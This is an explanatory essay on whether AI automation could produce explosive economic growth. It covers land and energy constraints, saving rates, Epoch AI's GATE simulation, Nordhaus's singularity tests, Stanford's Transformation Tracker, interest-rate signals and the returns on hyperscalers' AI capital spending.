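Even if robots could build factories, they would need land, electricity and investors willing to pay in advance. A shortage of electricity would only delay the loop, because an economy with enough money can build more power stations in a few years, but a shortage of land would cap it, because spending can't produce more land.

### What a fixed amount of land does to growth

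Land is the standard example of a *fixed factor*, an input whose supply people can't expand. Trammell and Korinek add one to an economy where machines can replace workers. If μ is land's share of income and W is the amount of land, output is then approximately

Y = A × K^(1−μ) × W^μ

Here A makes all production more efficient, not just machines. If people invest a constant fraction of output, capital eventually grows as fast as output, and land doesn't grow at all. So

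growth of Y = growth of A + (1 − μ) × growth of Y

growth of Y = growth of A / μ

When the model includes land, steady progress makes growth settle at a constant rate instead of rising every year, because there is a little less land for each new machine.

That constant rate can still be very high. By an estimate that Trammell and Korinek cite, natural resources receive less than 5% of income, and this share isn't noticeably rising. If μ is 5%, we divide A's growth rate by 0.05, so output grows 20 times as fast as A. Today, workers are scarce too and capital's share is about a third, so we divide by two thirds and output grows only 1.5 times as fast as A. If A improves by 1% a year, raising capital's share from 33% to 95% raises long-run growth from 1.5% to 20%.

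However, growth approaches its long-run rate very slowly. Ignoring depreciation, if the automated economy saves 20% of output, and output starts at a third of the capital stock, growth begins at about 7% a year and reaches only about 12% a century later. The smaller land's share, the higher the final growth rate and the longer the economy takes to approach it.

Nordhaus's model economy reaches that point sooner because its machines improve by 10% a year. The table shows his limiting case with land added and the saving rate and starting capital unchanged.

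| Year | Growth without land | Land's share 5% | Land's share 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 15.8% | 15.0% |
| 14 | 37% | 31% | 27% |
| 30 | 144% | 79% | 53% |
| Long run | No limit | 190% | 90% |

Land does end Nordhaus's acceleration, but only after growth has passed his 20% threshold for a singularity several times over.

Limited land is a bigger threat to workers than to investors. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, wages stagnate without a land constraint but fall towards zero with one, because people and machines compete for the same land. If machines are imperfect substitutes and all progress goes into improving them, wages rise in Trammell and Korinek's formula as long as the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is below 1/μ, where μ is land's share. If that share is 5%, wages rise for any σ below 20.

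### Land and research together

The argument changes if technology, A, doesn't grow at a constant rate. Dividing by μ multiplies its growth rate, so if research makes technology grow faster and faster, output does too.

Adding land to Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' model may change its results very little. If land takes 10% of income, reducing the shares of capital and labour in proportion, automating all production contributes 0.84 to the loop gain instead of 1, and general research contributes 0.50 instead of 0.53. The terms for software and chip research don't change. The share of tasks that must be automated for explosive growth, if it is the same in every sector, rises from 13.3% to 13.6%.

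Land matters more if AI takes over production before research. Without land in the model, automating all production and any amount of research is enough for an explosion. With a 10% land share, AI would have to do all production and about 3% of chip research or 16% of software research. Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that a resource share below 5% won't prevent hyperbolic growth if machines do all production and a non-negligible part of research.

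### When nothing can replace the scarce resource

These results assume that σ between land and everything else is one, so land's share of income never changes. If σ is below one, the share rises as land becomes scarcer, and the limit is much stricter. By the weak-links formula in the previous section, if a resource has a 5% share, unlimited amounts of everything else would raise output 20-fold when σ is 0.5, and only 3.6-fold when σ is 0.3. After that, output could grow only as fast as people learned to use the resource more efficiently.

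Estimates of σ for energy are well below one in the short run and higher over longer periods. Trammell and Korinek infer that the resource share has stayed low because technology keeps increasing how much can be produced from the same resources. The low share is therefore weak evidence that resources would stay unimportant if machines multiplied much faster than that technology improved.

Even in this case, growth could accelerate for a while. If machines do all the production and research, growth starts to slow only when the resource share exceeds the return to research, r. With r at a third and σ at 0.5, the share would have to rise from 5% to 33%, by which time output would be nearly seven times its starting level.

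Energy is physically abundant. Sunlight brings more than five thousand times as much energy to the Earth's surface as the world uses. Rare-earth metals are widespread at low concentrations, so using more energy can extract more of them. But fast growth would soon use up the spare energy. If energy use rose by 20% a year, it would match all of that sunlight in less than fifty years, compared with more than four centuries at 2% a year.

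### Would people keep saving?

Savings have to pay for the machines, and people might save less as they get richer. Nordhaus avoids this problem by assuming a constant saving rate. Higher interest rates could raise or lower saving, because each dollar saved earns more but people need to save fewer dollars to reach a given future income.

Economists usually describe the choice with this equation:

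growth of consumption = (interest rate − impatience) / θ

Here θ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption from year to year. If θ is 2 and impatience is 1% a year, an interest rate of 5% leads people to choose consumption growth of 2% a year. If more productive machines raise the interest rate to 41%, people choose 20% growth, which is possible only if they keep investing.

If machines do everything and we ignore depreciation, the interest rate equals A and capital grows at sA. As A rises, the saving rate therefore tends towards 1/θ, which is 50% if θ is 2 and 25% if θ is 4. A high θ slows the acceleration but doesn't stop it. Trammell and Korinek prove that saving can't fall fast enough to prevent superexponential growth unless θ rises without limit as people get richer. For example, if θ doubled every time the interest rate did, growth would stay roughly constant, as people would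 be so rich that they hardly cared about being richer later.

Automation could also raise the saving rate by moving income from wages to profits, because people who live mainly on income from capital currently save more than people who live on wages. The effect could go the other way if most of the capital belongs to retired people who want to spend their wealth.

### A simulation with investment costs

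Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how investment, AI progress and production interact in the world economy. An imaginary planner divides output between consumption and investment in chips, chip research, software research and ordinary capital. Computing power is used to train better models, which increases the fraction of tasks that AI can do, and to run the models as "digital workers" on those tasks. The extra output allows more consumption and more investment.

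The default run sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at about 0.6, so tasks that still need people hold growth back. Even so, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, while growth above 30% requires AI to be able to do 50–70%. The run gives world growth of 23% in 2027 and calls for $25 trillion of AI investment in 2025 alone. Potlogea and Ho consider the growth figure extremely unlikely to be correct.

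This default run already includes the cost of expanding quickly. In *GATE*'s technical paper, chips lose about 30% of their value a year, and the price of each new chip depends on how fast the total stock is growing. According to the paper, a chip factory takes roughly two years to build and start up. With one illustrative choice of parameters (a cubic cost and a one-year time scale), adding as many chips in a year as already exist raises the price of each new chip to 2.3 times the normal price, and adding three times as many as already exist raises it to seven times.

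These costs delay the loop but don't cap it, because they depend on the industry's growth relative to its size, so a larger industry can add more chips at the same price. They still weaken acceleration considerably. With the cubic cost, machines have to become about eight times as productive to double an already rapid growth rate, instead of twice as productive without it.

Three optional settings make the simulation more pessimistic:

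- Developers ignore most of the benefit that their research brings to others.
- Investors think there is a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over never find other work.

The first barely changes initial investment, but the first two together reduce it from 24% of world output to about 15%. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive near full automation.

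The simulation always reaches full automation in the end, even when investors fear that progress will stop at 30%. This makes it weaker support for explosive growth than it seems. It shows that investors' doubts alone wouldn't prevent an explosion, but it doesn't test whether those doubts are right.

Actual investment in 2025 was also far below $25 trillion. Potlogea and Ho see this partly as a sign that the world is investing too little, but they also say the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. The second explanation seems more likely to account for most of the gap. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model lets software replace people at every task, although many tasks would also need robots. Investors also have to consider what a data centre will earn for its owner, not just how much it will benefit the world. The *Epoch impact report 2025* still lists calibrating the model with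 real-world data as further work.

*GATE* may underestimate growth in other ways, because it holds general technology constant, which leaves out most of the research channel. Its dates are unreliable and could be too early or too late. Its more useful result is that high investment costs and cautious investors slow the growth from automation but don't eliminate it.

In the model, chips and software approach a maximum efficiency, and waste heat limits total computing to about 2 × 10^38 operations a year. That limit assumes the most efficient chips that current technology could produce, running on 1% of the solar energy the Earth receives. At a common estimate of the brain's computing speed, that much computing could run around 800,000 virtual workers for every person alive, so heat is unlikely to stop the loop in its early stages. Individual training runs may hit a limit much sooner. The paper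 cites an estimate that the time needed to move data between chips could severely restrict runs larger than 10^28 to 10^31 operations, but *GATE* leaves out this restriction.

### A 2023 estimate of the odds

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, review nine objections to explosive growth and find none decisive. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output ends up at least 30% above its previous peak. They think regulation could prevent it, but that this would generally require lasting global cooperation while AI kept getting cheaper to develop. They also object that people who cite land, energy and physical limits rarely calculate how much growth those limits would allow.

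They calculate what fast growth would require even if technology stood still. If AI systems can do any job, growth exceeds 30% a year when

cost of one AI worker < s^(10/7) × $150,000

The brain performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second, and at the assumed hardware prices, that much computing cost about $15,000. A saving rate of 20% would then be enough to keep the loop going. Delays of a few years between investing and getting the machines lower the predicted growth rate only slightly.

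The weak point is the assumption that AI software is as efficient as the brain. If an AI worker needed twice as much computing power as this implies, people would have to save 32% of output. If it needed ten times as much, even saving all output wouldn't quite be enough. Cheaper chips would reduce the saving required.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even". Davidson's 2021 report tentatively suggested 30%. Both figures are personal judgements. Erdil and Besiroglu made theirs in 2023, before AI companies had evidence that their own research was speeding up and before data centres ran short of memory chips. They also warned against high confidence in explosive growth, because the case for it relies on applying growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

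### Grid queues and memory chips

By late 2026, the immediate limits were in construction and manufacturing. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). Enlit World reported in April that they used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase.

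This is growth of nearly 16% a year, which is fast for electricity but slow compared with recent growth in computing. If AI facilities used 100 of the 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, the agency's projection implies that their consumption would grow by about 37% a year. To keep doubling its stock of computing power every seven months, the AI industry would then have to get about 2.4 times as much computing from each unit of electricity each year as the year before.

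The projection reflects current policies and expected demand, so a much richer economy could exceed it by building more power stations. But money can't immediately remove the delays in building data centres. The agency says slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into a working unit) are holding them back. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support, and some will never be built.

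A small industry can quickly run out of spare capacity, as has happened with memory. The market researcher IDC estimated that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity, Android Authority reported in December 2026. IDC expects smartphone prices to rise by about 29% in 2026 because of the shortage. Even if AI companies took all the memory that now goes into phones and PCs, their supply would only roughly double. Further growth would require new factories or using less memory for the same work.

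If r for software is high enough with a fixed number of chips, these shortages won't stop the research loop, though they will limit how many AI systems the rest of the economy can use.

Delays can also cap growth if they never get shorter. If chip makers needed two years to build each generation of factories and could at most double capacity each time, chip supply could grow by no more than 41% a year, however much investors spent. Progress in software alone wouldn't raise that limit, but AI could raise it by designing factories that are quicker to build, or by running construction sites and supply chains well enough to expand capacity tenfold in one round.

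## Do national accounts show a singularity approaching?

Shortages of chips and grid connections show that AI companies want to build quickly, but not that machines are replacing workers across the economy. If machines were doing so, national statistics should eventually show it. Nordhaus proposed six tests for American data, and the 2017 revision of his paper concludes that "the Singularity is not near". The published version, as excerpted in *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), calls this conclusion tentative and adds that the tests can give early warning.

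His data end between 2012 and 2015, before modern language models existed. Researchers at Stanford have since revised the tests and now apply them to current figures.

### Nordhaus's six tests

Each test looks for a change that Nordhaus expects when information capital takes over from labour.

| What should happen | What the data show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above one | 1.08 or 0.66, depending on the method | Ambiguous |
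| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up almost half a point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Down 0.2% a year from 2000 to 2012 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | 4.6% in 1960, 10.1% in 2012 | Positive |
| Productivity speeds up outside the computer industry | No general speed-up from 1987 to 2014 | Negative |

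The test of σ matters most in the model. Nordhaus's estimate falls below one once he allows for technology that favours capital or labour, as do his estimates for shorter periods. Other economists' estimates vary just as much. Nordhaus cites two studies from 2014, one with an estimate of 0.7 for manufacturing and the other with an estimate of about 1.25.

He also estimates σ between each kind of information capital and other capital, by comparing how much the information capital's price fell with how much its share grew. For information-processing equipment, σ is 1.57 from 1929 to 2015 but 0.71 after 2000. For software, it falls from 3.64 in the 1990s to 1.25 after 2000. So after 2000 firms were still substituting towards software, but less strongly than before, and computer prices were falling faster than firms' use of computers was growing.

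The productivity result is much clearer. Total factor productivity growth rose from the late nineteenth century until the 1950s, then slowed, and averaged 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014. Wages should also accelerate in the model, but real wage growth in American private business slowed from 2.6% a year in the 1990s to 1.5% from 2000 to 2013.

Official figures could be missing the acceleration. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that statisticians had no good way to measure what was happening in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus agrees that official figures understate some improvements, such as those in mobile phones. But businesses buy 77% of information technology, and if the statistics understate how much it improves, measured total factor productivity (TFP) should rise in the industries that buy it. An airline whose computers improve more than the statistics record, for example, would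 seem to get more flights out of the same inputs. From 1987 to 2014, TFP grew by 7.6% a year in computers and electronics, but by no more than 2.7% a year in any other industry Nordhaus lists.

Consumers buy the other 23%, which is worth about 2.5% of GDP. Nordhaus calculates that if statisticians understated progress in these products by 10% a year, they would understate overall productivity growth by 0.025 percentage points. The correct figure is 0.25 points (2.5% × 10%), which isn't negligible when TFP is growing by 1% a year. His conclusion still holds, because a constant error lowers measured growth by the same amount every year, and only a growing error could hide an acceleration.

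### Should capital grow faster than output?

The capital-output ratio is a less useful test than the others because it could move either way. Nordhaus uses official data that count better computers as more capital. On this measure, information-processing equipment grew 3.9% a year faster than output from 2000 to 2012, but it was too small a part of total capital to raise the overall ratio.

The next table shows what the ratio does in the simulation described earlier, where σ is 1.25 and machines improve by 10% a year.

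| Year | Growth of output | Change in ratio, counting improvements as capital | Change in ratio, counting only machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | +10% a year | none |
| 25 | 8.6% | +8% a year | −2% a year |
| 50 | 17.6% | +6% a year | −4% a year |
| 70 | 42% | +4% a year | −6% a year |

If statisticians captured every improvement, the ratio would rise by a smaller percentage each year and eventually level off. If they captured none, it would fall faster and faster. Official adjustments capture some improvements, so even an economy heading for a singularity could have a flat or falling ratio. The negative result on this test is therefore weak evidence against a singularity.

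### Why Nordhaus's singularity is a century away

For the two positive tests, Nordhaus calculates how long the trends would take to reach a capital share of about 80%, the level at which growth passes 20% a year in his simulation. Capital's share was around 40% in 2015. If it keeps rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, he estimates that it will reach 80% in about 2100, plus or minus 20 years.

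That date depends heavily on the year chosen as the start of the trend. Since 1990, the share has risen by about 0.2 percentage points a year, and at that pace it would take two centuries to reach 80%.

Information capital's share of all capital roughly doubled between 1960 and 2012. If the share kept growing by the same percentage each year, it would reach 80% around 2150. Nordhaus says only that reaching that level would take more than a century.

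In the model, extending a straight line from early data predicts the capital share quite well but the growth rate badly. A line through the first 25 years of the simulated capital share reaches 80% around year 62, about five years too late. A line through the growth rate over the same 25 years doesn't reach 20% until year 104, but the simulated economy reaches that rate in year 54. Growth accelerates late because it depends on capital's share multiplied by the growth of capital, and both are rising.

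Extrapolating in a straight line would be even less accurate if the economy were on a hyperbolic path. In the 50-year example from earlier, growth takes 25 years to rise from 2% to 4%. Extending that trend would put 20% growth another 200 years away, but on the hyperbolic path it takes only 20 more years.

A bigger problem, which came up with Hanson's objection, is that AI could raise σ and so change the trend. The extrapolation gives only a rough estimate of when a singularity would arrive with only the technology of 2000 to 2015.

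In the forum discussion *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter accepts the tests as evidence against an early singularity but still gives one a meaningful probability. The commenter argues that periods of acceleration tend to cluster, so several decades of slow growth should push back forecasts like Roodman's by at least 20 to 40 years. That seems a reasonable adjustment to a forecast based only on past growth, though it has the same weakness if AI changes how growth works.

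### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the importance of information capital. The Lab drops his test of σ because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain. It drops hidden productivity because nobody regularly publishes suitable figures, though it plans to add its own. It also drops the capital-output ratio, which could rise or fall as a singularity approaches. Some kinds of capital may multiply before automation raises output much, but eventually each unit of capital should produce more and more.

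The Lab's Transformation Tracker now has 12 indicators, including interest rates and energy use. On 1 July 2026 they read as follows.

| Indicator | Evidence of transformation |
|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | Strong |
| Software and research as a share of business capital | Strong |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
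| Software as a share of software and research capital | Mild |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild |
| Growth in energy consumption | Neutral |
| Output growth | Neutral |
| TFP growth | Neutral |
| Growth in output per hour | Neutral |
| Capital's share through the supply chain, electronics | Neutral |
| Capital's share through the supply chain, highest industry | Neutral |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". To rate an indicator, the lab fits a trend to data that typically run from 1997 to 2019. It then simulates how the indicator might have varied by chance after 2019 if it had stayed at its 2010 trend level. The lab rates the evidence as mild if the latest one-year average is higher than 80% of the simulations, strong if it is higher than 95%, and contradictory if it is in the bottom 20%.

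If nothing had changed since 2010, we would expect two or three of the 12 indicators to be mild or strong by chance, and two or three to be contradictory. Six are mild or strong and none is contradictory. This is more than chance would usually produce if the indicators were independent, but several of them overlap. Software, for example, affects at least three.

The choice of 2010 also matters, because an indicator that was already rising before 2019 can get a strong rating just by continuing to rise. The Lab allows this deliberately, since it considers a persistent trend to be evidence too. According to its notes, both strong indicators continue historical upward trends, and they measure much the same things as the two tests that were positive in 2017. They therefore provide little evidence about whether recent AI has changed anything.

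Information-processing equipment's share of business equipment had been falling when Nordhaus looked. It has since recovered, which fits the boom in data centres, but only to its level in the early 2000s, at the end of the dot-com boom.

### Following a dollar through the supply chain

A factory with no workers may still depend on people if its suppliers employ them. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab therefore calculates how much of each dollar spent on a product ultimately goes to capital rather than labour, all the way down the supply chain. For any product,

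traced capital share = capital's income at the final producer + sum of (spending on each input × that input's traced capital share)

where everything on the right is per dollar of sales.

Suppose a company sells a server for $100. It pays its workers $10, keeps $30 as income on its capital and spends $60 on chips. The chip maker pays $15 to workers, keeps $25 and spends $20 on materials, and the materials supplier splits its $20 equally between workers and capital. Capital receives $30 + $25 + $10 = $65, so the traced capital share is 65%. The share for the server company alone is 75%, because capital receives $30 of the $40 that the company doesn't spend on chips.

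If the traced share reached 100%, no one in the chain would earn wages. Machines could then make more machines without people, as in the economies where machines do all the production. This could start in one industry, so the Lab also tracks the industry with the highest share.

The share for electronics is flat or slightly falling, and the highest share in any industry is flat and below its peak from earlier this century. The electronics share is some of the best evidence that the self-replicating part of the loop hasn't started, because that industry makes information capital. A rise would be harder to interpret, because high profits at chip companies could push the share up even if those companies still needed just as many people.

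### The American economy in late 2026

Later GDP figures haven't changed the picture much. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), the official US estimate, reports that output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, or about 1.1% in three months, up from an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter.

Growth figures for single quarters are very noisy. The chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reports that the third-quarter figure for 2026 was 0.9 percentage points higher than the first estimate, and that a forecast from current data had growth slowing to 2.9% in the following quarter.

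If AI were already accelerating the whole economy, we would expect to see it early in output per hour, but in July the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no break from recent levels. Labour's share of income has been falling as capital's has kept rising.

A falling labour share with ordinary growth resembles the early years of Nordhaus's model. In the first decade of the simulation, capital's share rises by about seven percentage points while output growth rises by only about one, from 5% to 6%. A change that small could easily go unnoticed in an economy whose quarterly growth swings between 0% and 4%. So ordinary growth doesn't rule out the early stage of the process, and whether the economy is in that stage depends largely on why capital's share is rising.

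### Why else might capital's share rise?

Nordhaus counts all income other than labour compensation as capital income, including rent on housing, mineral royalties, depreciation and the earnings of the self-employed, which are partly pay for their work. He notes that some economists attribute much of the increase in capital's share to housing or to measurement problems. More expensive houses, for example, raise the measured share even if machines haven't replaced any workers. His estimate is therefore probably an upper bound.

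Depreciation could matter more as firms buy more chips. Suppose an owner of capital wants a return of 5% a year after depreciation. A $100 building that loses 2% of its value each year has to earn $7 a year, while $100 of chips that lose 30% a year have to earn $35. Gross domestic income includes all $35, although the owner is no better off than with the building. Labour's share of *gross* income can therefore fall without capital owners having more to spend.

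Benzell and Brynjolfsson (2019) argue for another explanation in *Digital Abundance and Scarce Genius*. Digital technology, they say, makes both labour and ordinary capital easier to reproduce, so income shifts towards a third input that technology can't copy, which they call "genius". By their measure, the shares of labour and capital have both fallen. If they are right, part of what statisticians record as capital's rising share is payment for genius. That would make a singularity less likely, because the economy can't accelerate by building more of an input that nobody can reproduce.

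Trammell writes in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that capital's share in developed countries has moved between 20% and 40%, so small changes are also weak evidence. A lasting rise well beyond 40% would be much stronger evidence than another few points within that range, especially if the traced share in electronics rose too.

### What would interest rates do?

Economists might be able to use interest rates to detect an acceleration before it happens, but they first have to agree on which way rates would move. Nordhaus writes in the 2017 draft that real interest rates would fall to zero, and compares this with a passage in which Keynes imagines capital becoming so abundant that it earns almost nothing. Trammell and Korinek expect rates to rise instead.

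Capital's return rises without limit in Nordhaus's own equations, which supports Trammell and Korinek. It falls to zero only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is below one, so Keynes's outcome occurs only when growth stagnates. In the simulation above, with a saving rate of 20%, capital earns about 8% a year at the start, 17% in year 25 and 51% in year 50. Borrowers would have to offer lenders similar returns.

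Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that rates should rise even earlier, as soon as investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and neither do people who expect AI to kill them. Both beliefs reduce saving and raise real interest rates. Chow and colleagues summarise this in a standard rule, which is the saving equation from the previous section rearranged:

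interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth of consumption

Impatience here includes the chance of dying. If impatience is 1%, θ is 1 and people expect 2% growth, the real interest rate is 3%. If they were certain that growth would be 2% for five years and 20% for the next five, the ten-year real rate would be 12%. The ten-year rate could therefore rise five years before GDP growth did.

The signal is much weaker if investors are unsure. With the same numbers, a 50% chance of the acceleration raises the ten-year rate to about 6.5%, and a 10% chance raises it to only 3.6%. A rate of 3.6% could easily have another cause. Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth, but not that they consider it impossible or that their expectations are correct.

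Real rates have moved far more than 0.6 points for reasons unrelated to AI. *What Next for r*?* (Rachel, 2025) estimates that changes in the supply and demand for capital lowered the natural rate of interest in advanced economies by about 5 percentage points over half a century. The natural rate is roughly the real rate that would prevail without temporary booms and slumps. Part of the recent sharp rise in market rates could be a reversal of the same forces.

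AI could even lower interest rates in the long run. In Caballero's (2026) model, AI shifts income towards owners of capital, who save more of it, and their extra saving gradually reduces the rate. The rate rises first, while optimistic investors pay for the boom. This mechanism differs from the one in Nordhaus's draft, and it doesn't overturn the result for an economy where the productivity of capital rises without limit. But it means that a successful AI boom could raise interest rates and then lower them without ever becoming a singularity.

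The Tracker's reading is consistent with this uncertainty. The reading is based on the yield on ten-year inflation-protected government bonds, which was high in July but not clearly outside its historical range.

### How early could anyone tell?

Nordhaus expects an approaching singularity to "flash warning signals", which would give people time to think about how to organise society. Li and colleagues calculate how much warning time people might have, in an experiment that makes detection as easy as possible.

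An observer watches improvements in AI arrive one at a time. Either they arrive at a steady average rate, or each one makes the next arrive slightly sooner on average. The observer knows the starting rate and exactly how strong the acceleration would be, sees every improvement, and has to decide which case it is with at most a 5% chance of error either way. When each improvement has only a small effect on the pace, the number of improvements needed is approximately

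3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

where ℓ is the proportional increase in the arrival rate after each improvement. If ℓ is eight times smaller, the observer needs four times as many improvements. The number doesn't rise eightfold because the effect compounds, so later improvements are much more informative than early ones.

For illustration, the paper assumes that AI initially improves at a pace equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, and that the feedback exponent e is 0.39.

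| Size of each improvement | Number needed | Average wait for them | Average time left before infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

An observer can recognise the acceleration with most of the time still left if progress consists of many small steps, but only near the end if it comes in a few big jumps. A company that counts small changes to its training code could therefore get more warning than an outsider who sees only major model releases.

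Real observers would do worse than the table suggests. Li and colleagues calculate, but haven't proved, that not knowing the starting rate would raise the number of improvements needed by about 60%. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of improvements would be enough. The experiment also assumes that the acceleration begins when the observer starts watching, but in practice it could begin at any time.

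Governments might not have enough time to respond even if they knew the process perfectly. Suppose they need twelve months to prepare and want a 95% chance of being ready. If each improvement doubles capability, they would have to start while the expected doubling time was at least 5.6 months. In the paper's example it is 4.5 months at the outset, so even starting immediately would not give them a 95% chance.

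GDP would take much longer to reveal an approaching singularity, although the process may be slower too. Suppose annual growth varies randomly around one of the two paths compared earlier, either steady 2% growth or a hyperbolic path that reaches infinity in 50 years, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, which is plausible for the United States. An economist who knew that these were the only possibilities could tell them apart, with the same 5% error, after about 29 years. On the hyperbolic path, growth would then be about 4.7%, and 21 years would remain. But actual economists would also have to rule out an ordinary boom, a recovery from a recession or a lasting rise to a new steady rate, which would take up some of those 21 years.

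## What has investment in AI capital returned so far?

An approaching singularity may be slow to show up in GDP, but companies report every few months what their AI capital cost and what it earned. "Return" can mean several things here, and a small example helps to separate them.

Suppose a cloud company pays $100 for a chip and rents it to a law firm for $45 a year. The chip does work that would otherwise cost the law firm $70 a year. The owner's return is 45% a year before costs, but the economy's return is 70%, because the law firm gains the other $25. A second chip would do work worth only $40 a year and rent for $30, because the law firm already uses the first for its most valuable work.

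The loop depends on how much output the *next* chip adds, because that determines how much extra output can be invested in the following round. Company accounts show the average return across all chips, which can be high even when another chip wouldn't be worth buying.

### How much does a chip have to earn?

A chip loses value because it wears out and because new chips get cheaper. Its owner also wants interest on the money, so

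required yearly earnings = price × (interest + depreciation + yearly fall in the price of new chips)

where depreciation means only wear and failure. Suppose a chip costs $100, investors want 10% a year, 5% of chips fail each year, and an equally good new chip gets 25% cheaper each year. The chip has to earn about $40 in its first year. (The exact figure is $38.75, because a chip that has failed can't also lose value through falling prices.)

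In the second year, competitors can buy an equally good chip for $75, so rents fall by a quarter too. The owner therefore collects about half of the chip's lifetime earnings in the first two years, and loses that half if the chip spends those years in a warehouse waiting for a grid connection.

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) assumes a required return of 15% and depreciation of 25%, so each dollar of AI capital has to earn 40 cents a year. The depreciation rate corresponds to a four-year life and already includes obsolescence, so adding a further fall in prices would count obsolescence twice.

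According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. At 40 cents a year per dollar of capital, it needs annual revenue of about $16 billion. Running costs are only 6% of that, so cheaper electricity would have little effect on its profitability. The life of the equipment matters much more. With average depreciation of 15%, which Wachter and Wachter use as an alternative because buildings outlast chips, the required revenue falls to about $12 billion.

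Reported profits also depend on how long servers are assumed to last. Between 2022 and 2025, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon lengthened the assumed life of their servers, with Microsoft and Alphabet moving from four years to six. This reduced their combined depreciation by more than $10 billion a year. In February 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some equipment, citing the pace of AI development. If companies buy $450 billion of servers, assuming a life of six years instead of four raises reported profit by $37.5 billion a year, even though the servers earn the same amount.

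### How much are companies spending?

Five American companies do most of the building: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Wachter and Wachter collected figures on these companies' capital spending from company filings and forecasts.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, $ billion | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Relative to US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

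The telecommunications boom peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. The comparison is rough, because the new figures include spending outside the United States and on things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The 2027 column is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate, because no company has issued a forecast for that year. Forecasts have been too low recently. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

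### What would justify the spending?

Wachter and Wachter work out how productive companies must expect AI to be if they are investing sensibly. In their model, the AI sector produces

Y = A^(1−α) × K^α

with α at a third. Companies keep buying capital until the last dollar earns the required 40 cents. This makes K proportional to A, so companies that want twice as much capital must think AI has become twice as productive. The calculation has four steps:

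1. In 2022, spending of $155 billion just replaced the capital that wore out. If a quarter wears out each year, the stock was worth $620 billion.
2. Productivity then jumps to m times its old level, and companies want m times as much capital.
3. From 2024 to 2027, they replace a quarter of the old stock once, buy the extra capital, and replace a quarter of the larger stock three times. The total cost is $620 billion × (1.75m − 0.75).
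4. Actual and forecast spending over the four years is $2,452 billion, so m is about 2.7.

The 2027 estimate makes up 44% of that spending. If companies spent only as much in 2027 as in 2026, m would be 2.4.

By this calculation, a 2.7-fold jump eventually adds about 5% to GDP. The AI sector must also spend an extra $286 billion a year replacing its equipment, which reduces the gain to about 4%. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

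| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | AI's share of output | Addition to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| One | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 58% |

Only the first row comes from investors' behaviour. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, so the other two rows show what would happen if AI improved again but are not evidence that it will. In the last row, which they call the "singularity" scenario, 58% over seven years is 6.8% a year. Even with ordinary growth added, that is less than half of Nordhaus's 20% threshold.

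After 2030, the chance of a jump in any year is 4%, which gives long-run growth of about 7% a year in the AI sector and eventually in the whole economy. The 4% is inferred from share prices. Dividends on the S&P 500 are about 1% of share prices, so if investors want a real return of 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by 7% a year. A 4% chance of a 2.7-fold jump produces that growth. But companies also pay investors by buying back shares. If buybacks were worth another 2% a year, the implied growth rate would be 5% and the chance of a jump about 3%.

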